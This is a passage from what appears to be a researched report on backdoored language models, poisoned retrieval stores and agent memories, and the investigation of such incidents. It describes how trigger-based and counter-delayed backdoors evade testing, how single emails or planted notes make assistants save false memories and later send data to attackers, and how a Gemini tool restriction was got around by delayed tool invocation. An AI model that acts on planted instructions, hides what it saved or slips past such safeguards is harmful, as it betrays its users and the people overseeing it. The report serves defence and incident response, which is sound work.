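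| Zhan and colleagues, 7 billion weights | Fine-tuning before release | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 100% | 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 30 billion weights | Fine-tuning before release | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 100% | 8% |
| Sanderson and colleagues, 1.7 to 8 billion weights | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning from people's preferences | Above 90% | Near zero |

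The rows are not directly comparable because Hu and colleagues allow 32 attempts and Zhan and colleagues allow only one. The difference between the first and last rows still needs explaining, especially as both teams used preference data from the same public collection, Anthropic's examples of helpful and harmless answers. Those data train a model to refuse harmful requests. Sanderson and colleagues had planted a failure to refuse, so the clean training worked directly against the backdoor. Hu and colleagues had planted a computer command, which such conversations seldom involve. The experiments differ in other ways, but this suggests that later training removes a backdoor mainly when it covers the situation in which the backdoor acts. A developer who doesn't know about the backdoor can't deliberately choose training data that covers that situation.

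In the work of Zhan and colleagues, almost all of the reduction in the backdoor's success came from supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning did not remove what remained. In one test of the 30-billion-weight model, success rose from 6 to 12 cases in 100 during reinforcement learning, although a change that small could be chance. The researchers also showed that a backdoor designed to last can survive training much better. One such version still worked in 76% of trials at the end. However, planting the backdoor made the 30-billion-weight model much less capable. It solved 33.7% of a set of software problems before the poisoning and 6.7% after it, so a developer who compared it with the original would have seen that something was wrong.

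Syros and colleagues saw a smaller loss and partly repaired it with reinforcement learning. Their smaller model then scored 35.6% on one coding test, against 31.0% for the clean original, and slightly lower than the original on another. The larger model stayed seven points below the original on the second test, mostly because it ran out of time more often.

Later training can also make a backdoor visible for the first time. In the experiment of Hu and colleagues, the backdoor's success rate was low immediately after pre-training because the model had not yet learned the conversation format in which an agent receives requests. The rate rose after clean fine-tuning taught the model that format. An investigator who tested saved checkpoints in order would see normal behaviour before fine-tuning and harmful behaviour after it, and could wrongly conclude that the fine-tuning data were poisoned.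 Retraining from the earlier checkpoint, which already contains the backdoor, would bring the harmful behaviour back.

A compromise can have more than one insertion date, and the last clean snapshot is the one from before the first. Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoning the later preference data for reinforcement learning also had little effect by itself, even when they corrupted 5% of it. The backdoor worked when they combined this with poison in the earlier fine-tuning data. If responders find only the later poison and restore the model from just before it, they keep the earlier poison, and that model may well pass a safety test.

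### Triggers that wait for a date or a count

A language model's weights contain no clock, so a time-based trigger needs a date in the text the model reads, such as the year in the instructions that Hubinger and colleagues used. Many products insert the current date into every conversation, which would be enough. Testers can also insert a future date and see what the model does. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) lists several designs of this general type, including one called Sleeper Cell, in which a model that uses tools behaves normally until a specified time.

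Some backdoors are triggered by an event in the model's own history. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes that Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) showed that fine-tuning can itself be the trigger. A company could download such a model, find nothing wrong in testing, and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on its own harmless data. Its incident responders would search that data for poison and find none.

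Counting is harder, because a model ordinarily keeps nothing from one request to the next unless another part of the system stores it. In *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed the model's structure to get around this, adding a small piece of logic that counts how often the trigger has appeared. Until the count passes a set threshold, this logic suppresses the harmful behaviour even when the trigger is present. After that, it pushes the model towards the attacker's chosen answer.

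The attacker must be able to alter the model file while someone is packaging or distributing it. Poisoned training data alone would not produce the counter, though the researchers also used poisoned examples, normally 10% of the data, to adapt the model to the added logic. They tested the attack on BERT-base, a 2018 language model, which they used to sort short texts into categories. The trigger was a pair of rare letter combinations, and the threshold was 500 appearances.

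| Test set | Accuracy of a clean model | Accuracy of the backdoored model on normal text | Success after activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSOL (hate speech) | 96.3% | 95.5% | 99.2% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 92.5% | 91.9% | 98.7% |
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 85.2% | 84.6% | 99.8% |
| Twitter | 95.1% | 94.2% | 100% |

The paper's abstract reports accuracy above 94% on normal text, but this is true of only two of the four test sets. Comparison with the clean model is more useful, and it shows a loss of less than one percentage point in each case. The backdoor had almost no effect for the first 400 appearances of the trigger, produced a few early failures between 400 and 500, and then worked nearly every time. The success rate was zero in runs with only 100 or 400 poisoned samples, which were too few to reach the threshold. Even a tester who had guessed the trigger and tried it 400 times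 would probably have declared the model clean.

The paper's description of the delay is inconsistent. Its formula gives a threshold of 22 appearances, not 500, when used with the values listed for the sensitivity tests. The plotted results do change at 500, so the error seems to be in the description and not in the experiment, but anyone repeating the work would have to resolve the discrepancy.

A counter ties the activation date to how much people use the system. Roughly,

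dormancy in days = threshold ÷ appearances of the trigger per day.

Ding and colleagues imagine a financial chatbot that starts recommending a fraudulent share after 10,000 questions about it. If two banks installed the same file on the same morning, one whose customers ask 100 such questions a day would see the change after 100 days, and one with 20 a day would see it after 500. If the second bank checked its chatbot after hearing about the first bank's trouble, the answers would still look normal.

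By default, the prototype's counter returns to zero whenever someone reloads the model. A service that restarts every night might never reach the threshold unless the attacker also stored the count. Restarting would contain the compromise temporarily, but responders might mistake this for a fix. The reset could also undermine the investigation, because an analyst who copies the model file to a laboratory machine starts a fresh count, and the copy behaves normally. To preserve the evidence, the team would have to save the running program's state before shutting it down.

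Ding and colleagues argue that a delay removes the usual need for a rare trigger, so everyday words could serve as triggers. They have not demonstrated this, because their experiments used only rare letter combinations. They also accept that a person who inspects the model's structure by hand could find the added logic. Their prototype classified text, and the design has not been tested in a large model that writes text or operates a computer.

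### What tests before release can miss

Developers commonly test new models on ordinary tasks. After pre-training, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on a group of general tests, against 58.3% for the clean one. Those scores would not have delayed a release, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls detecting poisoned models inherently challenging for this reason. Tests that look for harmful behaviour do better only if they include the trigger, and a backdoor that uses a counter can evade even those tests.

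Researchers who planted a backdoor already know its trigger, and their success rates assume that the trigger has appeared. They do not measure how often a user would supply it. None of these teams kept a compromised model in service for months to see when somebody noticed. Their experiments show that a backdoor can remain dormant through several rounds of training or hundreds of appearances of its trigger, but do not establish how many days one typically stays dormant.

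These experiments also cannot show how many models in use contain a backdoor. A few public models have one by design. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless trigger during pre-training, a Latin phrase that switches the model's output from English to French. Such models are useful for practice because the trigger is already known. Estimating how common malicious backdoors are would require examining a large sample of released models with a method that works without knowledge of the trigger.

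## Experiments on poisoned knowledge stores and agent memory

An attacker who plants a document or a memory note does not need to change the model's weights. Restoring an earlier model or retraining it would fix nothing, because the harmful text is in the knowledge or memory store. The model misbehaves only when the software retrieves that text.

### From a planted note to an action

*MemHarmBench* (2026) tests agents that keep memories between sessions. In one example, a user imports a note that tells the agent to use a firm called Harbor Clearing in future expense summaries, and the agent saves this as a default rule. In a later session, the user asks for a routine summary, and the agent names Harbor Clearing as the recipient instead of Northstar Travel. The rest of the summary is what the user asked for, so nothing prompts them to investigate.

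Once the agent saves the note as a rule, the entry no longer shows that it came from outside. It looks like any other saved preference, and most of those come from the user. Memory software can obscure the origin further because it often rewrites what it receives, extracting single facts from a session or merging new entries with old ones. When the rule is retrieved for a later request, the model reads it as trusted background. If the agent then acts on the false rule, the software may save a record of that session too, which adds a second version of the rule with a later date and the agent as its author.

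In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how often such copies turn up. They gave agents sequences of 3 to 35 tasks of one kind, such as banking or travel booking, with a new session for each task. During the first task, the agent read content to which the researchers had added one malicious instruction, such as to send ten dollars to a certain account. They compared five memory systems and checked which poisoned entries each later session retrieved. In the runs where an AI system had refined the instruction's wording beforehand, between 37% and 63% of the sessions that retrieved any poisoned entry retrieved at least one written or rewritten after the first task. In one memory system, Graphiti, 17.5% of the sessions that retrieved any poisoned entry retrieved only these later ones. A responder who took the date of a later entry as the insertion date would start the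 timeline too late.

An agent can also move a planted item to a more influential place. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex, two coding agents that can keep their memory in ordinary text files. One planted instruction, in a file of project preferences, told the agent to install an outdated software package with known security flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did not install the package, but it wrote the instruction into the file that Codex loads at the start of every session and told the user to install it. Anyone who later checked that file's history would find an edit made by the agent itself.

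### Poisoned document stores

The early experiments targeted document stores. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) assumed an attacker who could add texts to a store and had picked a question in advance. In a store of millions of texts, adding five per question produced the attacker's answer 90% of the time. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reported an effective attack with one text per question. Neither paper tested a delay, since the researchers queried stores that already contained the poisoned texts.

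Many products add a step called reranking, in which a second model reorders the retrieved passages by relevance. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, found that many existing attacks became much weaker after this step and depended heavily on passage length. Their own new attack did better. A planted document that fails today could therefore start working when the operator changes the passage length or replaces the reranker, and responders would probably blame that change.

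### Memories planted through ordinary use

*AgentPoison* (2024) reported an average attack success rate above 80% against three agents, which handled autonomous driving, question answering and health records, with less than 0.1% of the stored material poisoned. However, *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the attacker had to write directly to the agent's memory and also get a trigger into the victim's request. Like the document experiments, *AgentPoison* showed what poisoned memory does once it is in place, with no waiting period.

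Dong and colleagues dropped both assumptions. Their attack, MINJA, needs only an ordinary account on an agent whose memory all users share. The attacker asks questions phrased so that the agent's own answers become false records. In one test, these records led the agent to treat one patient's data as stored under another patient's number, so it looked up the second patient when asked about the first. Across three agents and four datasets, 98.2% of the attack questions planted a record, and 76.8% of the test questions about the chosen subject led the agent to the reasoning the attacker wanted. The researchers mixed the attacker's questions with 30 to 50 unrelated ones from ordinary users. The effect therefore appeared in later requests, but the experiment did not measure how it changed over time.

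Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, assumed an attacker who can supply a document, such as a project's README file, to an agent that runs code it finds in documents. The agent they attacked keeps records of past successes and imitates them. Their document built a memory of 110 such records, ten of them poisoned with advice to take unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping data checks. Across 12 test requests, 23 of the 48 records the agent retrieved (48%) were poisoned, although poisoned records made up 9% of the memory.

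Srivastava and He describe the result as a lasting change in behaviour, but they counted retrieved records and did not report how often the agent followed them. A lasting effect is plausible because the memory file persists between sessions, but they published no measurements of the effect over successive sessions.

### A false memory from one email

In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the whole sequence on personal assistants that read their users' mail. Their attack, MemGhost, is a single email written by a language model they trained for the purpose. The attacker cannot see how the agent responds or try again. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent saved the false memory, gave the user no sign of it, and acted on it in a new session with the email no longer in view.

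The experiment covered 56 test cases under several conditions. The agent checked the mail either on a schedule with nobody watching or when a user asked it to. In a further test, the user also asked the agent to list what it had checked and done.

| Model | Success, scheduled check | Success, user asks for a check | Success, user also asks what the agent did | False memory saved in that last test |
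|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 1.8% | 67.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% | 23.2% | 33.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% | 19.6% | 94.6% |

Asking the agent what it had done rarely kept the false memory out. It mostly made the agent mention what had happened, so a user who read the reply would detect the false memory within minutes of its insertion. But a scheduled check often produces no reply.

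The selection of test cases favours the attack. Zhang and colleagues wrote 200 cases and kept the 108 in which the false memory produced the intended behaviour when placed directly into OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, running GPT-5.4. If the discarded cases would also have failed by email, the success rate for that assistant over all 200 would be about 47% (0.54 × 87.5%) rather than 87.5%.

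Five simple attacks, which told the agent outright to save the memory and say nothing about it, never worked on the stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6. Gadgil and colleagues had similar trouble when they first tried to make coding agents overwrite their own memory files. Planting a memory in these agents therefore takes some skill, though the attacker can do the work beforehand on a copy of the software. Filters may not stop the finished attack. DataSentinel, a program that inspects incoming text for injected instructions, missed 92% of the MemGhost emails.

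### What happens over several sessions

MemGhost was tested in the session right after planting, while *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) left two unrelated sessions in between. In the first session, the agent looked up company rules and found a document disguised as a compliance policy, containing an instruction to copy outgoing email to an outside address. In the fourth session, the user asked the agent to draft a project update. Of 29 hosted models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, seven sent the attacker an email in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven more did so in some runs.

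GPT-5.4 never emailed the attacker in 40 runs, although its memory held the attacker's address every time. The user had asked only for a draft, so it sent no email to anyone. When Leong changed the final request to supply the content and ask the agent to send it, GPT-5.4 emailed the attacker in 20 of 20 runs. A responder could easily declare a suspicious memory harmless after testing it with a request that doesn't trigger the attack.

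Gadgil and colleagues began each trial with the malicious text already in the agent's files. They tested the agent, ran one ordinary session, and tested it again, with ten trials for each model. Claude Opus 4.7 never obeyed an instruction to add code that would reveal the user's private key, but it left the instruction in place in all ten trials, so a weaker model could later read it. Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed in six of the first tests and all ten of the second. According to the researchers, the agent took the code left in the project from the first test as a precedent. Deleting the instruction from memory at that point would not have removed the code.

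Yang and colleagues followed the longest sequences, and their counts show the stages at which a planted instruction fails to lead to an action. The figures below are for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and an instruction whose wording had not been refined. They exclude anything the agent did in the first session.

| Memory system | Instruction saved | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed | Sequences with at least one such task |
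|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

Mem0 often failed to save the instruction because it keeps only the facts it extracts from a session. Graphiti saved the instruction but searches a set of short facts. In one run the researchers inspected, the full instruction was in storage but not in the facts the agent received. Refined wording raised the values in the last column to between 30% and 71%.

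Other sequences mixed four kinds of work and ran to as many as 60 tasks. In four of the systems, the effect weakened as more tasks passed. In Letta, it stayed at about 15% of tasks even more than 30 tasks later. Letta includes a core set of notes in every session, so a planted instruction that gets into those notes is present even if a search would not retrieve it.

### Compared with a compromise in the weights

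Responders can read and delete a stored item, which they can't do with a backdoor. If the store logs its writes, they can also look up when the item arrived and which session wrote it. They can also repeat a request with and without the item.

A false memory is also easier to plant than a trained-in backdoor. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents in a training set, and the backdoor existed only once the developer had trained on them. A false memory can come from one email and take effect in the next session. Replacing the model removes a trained-in backdoor but leaves a false memory in place for the new model to read. Yang and colleagues refined their instructions using GPT-5.6 Luna, and the same wording also affected another OpenAI model and two from DeepSeek and Z.AI, though the rates varied widely.

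Deleting the memory entry may not be enough if the document it came from is still in the knowledge store. Leong tried removing the tool that agents use to recall memories. This blocked the attack for eight of nine models in the main test, but three models in a follow-up found the malicious document again and worked from it. One of them, Mistral Large 3, still sent the attacker an email in 39 of 40 runs.

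A compromised model affects everyone who uses it, and MINJA showed that a compromised shared memory can do the same. The evidence that a compromise can spread from one agent to another is weaker. Leong had one model write to a shared memory and another read from it, but does not count the result as a demonstration because a software fault affected the data.

### How full and varied the store is

*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) presents another memory attack but does not rank it against MINJA, AgentPoison and MemoryGraft, because the attacks differ in their targets, the access they assume and how success is defined. Even a single attack's success rate can change several-fold depending on what is already in the store. Many of these experiments used small stores and questions the researchers chose. Leong's document store held three documents, two of them malicious, so the agent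 was almost certain to find them.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated MINJA on a health-records agent and varied what the memory already contained. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini. With six legitimate records, two of them about the same patient, it succeeded less than 7% of the time. On a small Llama model, the success rate fell from 53% to zero. The protection depended partly on settings, and the rate on GPT-4o-mini rose to 38% when the agent retrieved ten records per question instead of three. The retest used older models, a single pair of patients and two to four planting questions per attempt, compared with the 10 or 15 that Dong and colleagues used.

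Dong and colleagues had also tested this by raising the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100. The attack's success rate fell from 69% to 31% on one hospital dataset but stayed above 80% on another and on a shopping task. They suggest that questions in the first dataset are short and similar, so ordinary records compete more closely with the poisoned ones. In both studies, the amount of stored material seems to matter less than how much of it resembles the question someone later asks. A false record about a rarely discussed supplier or an old boiler would have few genuine records to compete with.

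Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna with fuller memories by loading about 48 ordinary conversations before the tasks began. All five memory systems retrieved the planted instruction less often, and with Letta the agent no longer obeyed it at all. With Memora the agent obeyed it in only 5% of later tasks, but 45% of the sequences contained at least one such task. At that rate, a user could work with the agent for weeks before it obeyed the planted instruction.

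## Cases in deployed products

Evidence from products in public use comes from three kinds of cases. In a researcher demonstration, someone attacks their own account on a real product and reports the attack to its maker. In commercial manipulation, a business tries to bias other people's assistants in its own favour. In a hostile attack, intruders try to steal from people or damage their systems.

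### Demonstrations against assistants' memories

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, has demonstrated attacks on the memories of ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot and published the results on the blog Embrace The Red.

In the ChatGPT case, which became public in September 2024, text from an untrusted source could plant an instruction in the Mac app's memory. According to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024), the app could then send the attacker everything the user typed and ChatGPT answered, including in later conversations. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

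Gemini was harder to attack because Google generally stopped it from using sensitive tools (functions an assistant can call, such as one that saves a memory) while it was reading untrusted material. Rehberger got around this restriction with a technique called delayed tool invocation, which grew out of tests of Google's assistant described in Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*. Hidden text in a document adds a conditional instruction to the conversation. The assistant carries it out only when the user later types an ordinary reply such as "yes", and by then treats the action as the user's own request.

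Rehberger describes in *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, published on Embrace The Red, how Gemini saved a note that its user was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat. He reported this in December 2024, and Google rated both the likelihood and the impact of such an attack as low. Gemini shows a notice with a link to the saved entries when it saves a memory, so an attentive user could catch a false one the day it was saved. Schneider argues in *Memory poisoning in AI agents* (2026) that users rarely notice these notices, but gives no figures.

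Rehberger's attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version sold to businesses, did more damage. After the user uploaded a document, asked for a summary and answered a follow-up question, Copilot saved a malicious instruction to its memory. When the user pasted a password into a new conversation, Copilot's reply made the browser send the password to Rehberger's server. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* dates Microsoft's fix for the planted memory to 6 December 2025 and its fix for the data leak to 5 March 2026.

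Rehberger thinks the December fix mostly filters incoming content. If so, it would have protected users against new attacks without removing any malicious memories Copilot had already saved, so a company could have installed the fix and closed the case with them still in place.

In the Gemini and Copilot demonstrations, the instruction took effect at the next reply in the same conversation. The lasting effect came from the saved memory, and neither demonstration included a delay of days.

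### Microsoft's scenario of a longer delay

In June 2026, Microsoft described a case with a longer delay. A user opens a shared document containing hidden instructions to leak the user's schedule, and the assistant takes no action. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions, and the assistant saves the attacker's content to its memory. From then on, the attacker receives every update to the schedule.

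Microsoft labels this scenario hypothetical but says it reflects patterns seen in real research, and credits cases reported by Rehberger, Håkon Måløy and Gal Zror. It does not say whether any of those cases involved a days-long delay.

The order of events would affect an investigation. In Rehberger's tests, the assistant saved the memory in the same conversation in which it read the document, so the memory entry was dated close to the insertion. In Microsoft's scenario, the entry appears days after the document. An investigator who relied on the memory updates that Copilot now logs would start the timeline at the second conversation and might never look for the document. Microsoft also doesn't say where the instruction is stored between the two conversations. Responders would have to clean that location too, whether it is a saved chat history or something else.

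Måløy has published an attack on Copilot in Word, though it may not be the one Microsoft credits him for. A hidden instruction in one document made Copilot alter the next document it helped to write. TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* describes a demonstration in which Copilot halved every financial figure in a quarterly report, copied the hidden instruction into the report and did not tell the user about either change. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports that the attack kept working after the original file was gone, because the new document carried the instruction.

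Another demonstration involved Copilot Personal, the consumer version. *CoSnitch Makes Copilot Leak Data and Remember Attackers (CVE-2026-24301)*, from the security vendor PointGuard AI, describes malicious guidance that reportedly stayed in the assistant's memory after passwords were changed and open sessions were ended. Those steps had contained the stolen-password incident within minutes.

### Businesses that plant recommendations

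The best evidence that people outside research try to alter assistants' memories comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts designed to plant a promotional memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. Microsoft says that real businesses, not hackers or scammers, were behind every case.

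The businesses typically placed the prompt behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it produced a summary of the page, but the prompt in the link also instructed the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Vendors offered free software for making such buttons and advertised it as a way to improve a company's visibility in AI answers.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the memory or whether anyone received a biased recommendation as a result. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some behaviours reported earlier. Its account of a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier after such a click is hypothetical. The count of attempts was based on email, so it misses any button that appeared only on a web page.

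A company checking whether its own staff had clicked would have had trouble looking back far enough. The search queries Microsoft published for its security customers cover one week, or up to 30 days with a changed setting, while Microsoft itself examined 60 days. The saved memory might be the only trace of an older click.

### Durable Task and the Miasma worm

The clearest hostile attacks for comparison involved ordinary software. In May 2026 and again in June, attackers compromised Durable Task, a Microsoft toolkit for running programs with long sequences of steps. Developers download its Python package about 417,000 times a month. Neither attack altered an AI model, but the second targeted people who use AI coding tools. Investigators had far better records than in any of the memory cases but still could not agree on how the second compromise began.

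On 19 May, the attackers published three malicious versions of the package, which stole passwords and access keys for cloud services. OSV's *Malicious code in durabletask (PyPI)* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, dates all three to between 16:19 and 16:54 UTC. It also lists a security certificate issued for the attackers' server on 16 May, which suggests three days of preparation. The security company Wiz concludes in *durabletask* that the attackers had taken over an account on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, during an earlier wave of attacks. Between 15:08 and 15:16 on 19 May, they used that account against the project, whose stored secrets included the access key for publishing the package. The malicious versions were gone within hours.

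On 5 June, attackers added malicious files to Durable Task's source code on GitHub. The files ran a password-stealing program when a developer opened the project in the AI coding tools Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Cursor, or in the code editor VS Code. For Cursor, the attackers wrote an instruction telling the AI agent that running the program was part of setting up the project. According to the security company StepSecurity, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), the change came through the same contributor's account as the May attack.

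That afternoon, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within 105 seconds. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft* infers from which repositories were disabled that GitHub chose them by organisation and owner. Some may therefore have contained nothing harmful, although some reports describe all 73 as compromised. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* called the exact extent of the breach unclear. Microsoft later restored the repositories and notified a small number of customers.

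Researchers attribute the June attack to Miasma, a worm that steals developers' credentials and uses them to infect more projects. OpenSourceMalware at first called the link circumstantial, before StepSecurity published its analysis of the malicious change.

OpenSourceMalware suggested that the May clean-up had been incomplete and that whoever held the credentials then "plausibly never fully lost them". Microsoft has not confirmed this, as Windows Report's *Microsoft Restores 73 GitHub Repositories After Security Incident Linked to Miasma Attack* points out. StepSecurity left three explanations open, and each implies a different start date and a different repair:

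- If nobody fully replaced the contributor's credentials after 19 May, the June attack was a continuation of the first, and containment had been failing for 17 days. The team should replace the credentials.
- If the worm stole new credentials when the contributor opened an infected project, June was a new breach that began on the contributor's own computer. New credentials would be at risk until someone cleaned that computer.
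- If the attackers used another contributor's credentials and put the first contributor's name on the change, both the start date and the compromised account are unknown. Replacing the first contributor's credentials would not help.

NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports that the attackers dated the malicious change to 2020. Whoever submits a change can set its date, so an investigator can't rely on that date and needs the hosting site's own record of when the change arrived.

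The worm also planted a decoy access key on the victim's computer, and revoking that key could trigger a command to delete the user's files. A responder who followed the usual containment advice to revoke every suspicious key at once might cause the worst damage of the incident.

Signatures did not reliably separate good packages from bad ones either. In an analysis of 2 June, Microsoft described how Miasma's operators took control of a Red Hat publishing system and used it to release more than 90 malicious versions of 32 packages. The packages carried authentic provenance signatures, which certify where and how software was built. The signatures were correct about the origin because Red Hat's own system had published the packages. When the worm spread to other packages, it also forged such signatures. Paganini (2026), in *Miasma Worm Compromises 73 Microsoft GitHub Repositories*, observes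 that these schemes cannot detect when a legitimate publisher's credentials have been stolen.

The May attack on Durable Task would have been easier to catch by comparing the published packages with the project's GitHub repository. The attackers uploaded the three packages directly, and the repository had no matching releases or automated builds. This check would have been less useful against the Red Hat packages, which went through the normal publishing process.

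### What the public record contains

The table gives the four dates for each case. For software, incorporation means downloading or installing it. Nobody had to discover the demonstrations, so for them the last column gives the date they were reported to the maker or published. Microsoft's hypothetical scenario has no dates.

| Case | Grade | Insertion | Incorporation | Activation | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
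| ChatGPT memory | Researcher demonstration | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Public in September 2024 |
| Gemini memory | Researcher demonstration | Late 2024, day unknown | Same conversation | Unknown | Reported December 2024 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot memory | Researcher demonstration | By 19 November 2025, day unknown | Same conversation | A later conversation, day unknown | Full attack reported 19 November 2025 |
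| Copilot Personal memory | Researcher demonstration | By December 2025, day unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Reported December 2025 |
| Copilot in Word | Researcher demonstration | By 6 March 2026, day unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Reported 6 March 2026 |
| Planted recommendations | Commercial manipulation | Day of each click, unknown | Unknown, if it happened | Unknown, if it happened | Published 10 February 2026 |
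| Durable Task, May | Hostile attack | 19 May 2026, 16:19 to 16:54 UTC | Each installation, unknown | First use after each installation, unknown | Within hours |
| Durable Task, June | Hostile attack | By 5 June 2026, exact time unknown | Each download, unknown | Each opening in an affected tool, unknown | 5 June 2026, by 16:00:50 UTC |

No case has a public activation date, so nobody outside can calculate how long the material lay dormant.

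Counting entries in an incident database would not give a better picture. The OECD's AI incident monitor uses AI-generated summaries, and one entry is headlined *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025), although its text attributes the attack to researchers, including Rehberger. Another entry, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), puts the number of companies behind the attacks at over 50, apparently by confusing the 50 prompts with the 31 companies responsible for them.

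None of the cases above involves a backdoor planted in training data, and Matsuoka's review of the public evidence up to August 2026 includes no confirmed case of one in a released model. However, this is only one researcher's review, and such a backdoor could exist without leaving any evidence to find. Even when someone supplies the trigger, the result may look like the ordinary mistakes that developers already expect from language models.

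A victim who suspects poisoning may still be unable to prove it. If an agent has stored summaries of emails without recording their sources, as in an example Schneider gives, the company may be unable to explain a fault and so have no incident to report.

Victims also have reasons to keep quiet, and outsiders can seldom check. The Durable Task case became public partly because the repositories were public and their disappearance broke other developers' software. Microsoft told those developers that the cause was an "internal management issue" before it confirmed that it was investigating malicious content. If a company found poisoned data in the private data behind its own chatbot, no comparable group of outsiders would have seen the problem. Researchers like Rehberger can test an assistant's memory with an ordinary account, but they cannot inspect a commercial model's training data.

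A rough calculation shows how little the lack of reports rules out. Suppose n compromises exist, and each independently has a probability q of leading to a confirmed public report. The chance of seeing no reports at all is

(1 − q)^n.

If q, the chance that a given compromise is reported, is 1%, fifty compromises would produce no reports about 61% of the time. If q is 20%, twenty compromises would produce no reports only about 1% of the time. These values are invented, since nobody knows the real one, but they show that a lack of reports is much better evidence against many conspicuous attacks than against a few quiet ones.

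Attackers may also have had little reason to poison training data. A poisoned software package can steal passwords as soon as somebody runs it, whereas a poisoned document has to get through a developer's filters and into a training run, and then has no effect until its trigger appears. Criminals who want credentials quickly will probably keep using poisoned packages. The delay would matter less to a spy or saboteur, who would also be more careful to avoid discovery.

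## What published playbooks and reporting rules require

When the auditor at the purchasing firm reported the bad advice on 3 June, the security team would have looked for a response procedure. Several organisations publish such procedures, and laws in Europe and the United States set deadlines for reporting incidents to the authorities. Most of this material helps a team that already knows roughly when its incident began.

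Five documents cover the main kinds of guidance. The NIST guide by Nelson and colleagues covers computer incidents in general. CoSAI's guidance and OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) adapt the same incident response cycle to AI systems. Microsoft says its own teams take an hour to reduce harm and a day to look for related cases, then repair the problem at its source. Meghnagi and colleagues, consultants at Deloitte Italy, wrote an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in August 2026.

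| Document | Must the team find the insertion date? | Must it save evidence before containment? | Does it get a definition of the last clean snapshot? | Must it trace descendants? | Must it reopen past outputs and decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues | Partly: sequence of events and root cause | Must keep evidence, order left open | No: must check backups | Partly: other affected machines and services | No |
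| CoSAI | No: review timeline starts at detection | Yes | No: "safe snapshots" | Partly: embeddings and training data | Partly: must identify affected users |
| OWASP | Partly: "initial compromise point" | Must keep evidence, order left open | No: "trusted versions" | Yes, for models, datasets and services | Partly: must count affected decisions |
| Microsoft | No | No: containment comes first | No | Partly: related items | No |
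| Meghnagi and colleagues | Partly: logs should show when it started | No order given | No | Partly: whatever the session could reach | No |

A "no" does not mean that the writers think the step is unnecessary. CoSAI and OWASP both present their guides as additions to ordinary incident response, so a team should read them alongside the NIST guide.

### When the incident began

Nelson and colleagues tell responders to determine the sequence of events, which assets each event involved, and the underlying cause. A team that did this thoroughly in the purchasing case would eventually trace the sequence back to 12 January. But a sequence that starts on 20 May can look complete, and the guide does not require the team to show that nothing happened earlier.

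OWASP's incident form has a field for the date and time of detection but none for when the incident started. OWASP also asks the team to identify the "initial compromise point", such as poisoned data, but this is a place in the system rather than a date. The team identifies it in the review after recovery, when it has already chosen a version to restore. CoSAI asks for root causes earlier, during eradication, but the timeline in its later review runs "from detection through resolution". For the purchasing firm, that timeline would start on 3 June and omit the 142 days before it.

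OWASP's main example of poisoning may explain the emphasis on detection. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse. Tay began doing so within hours and Microsoft withdrew it within a day, so the detection date would have been a good enough substitute for the insertion date.

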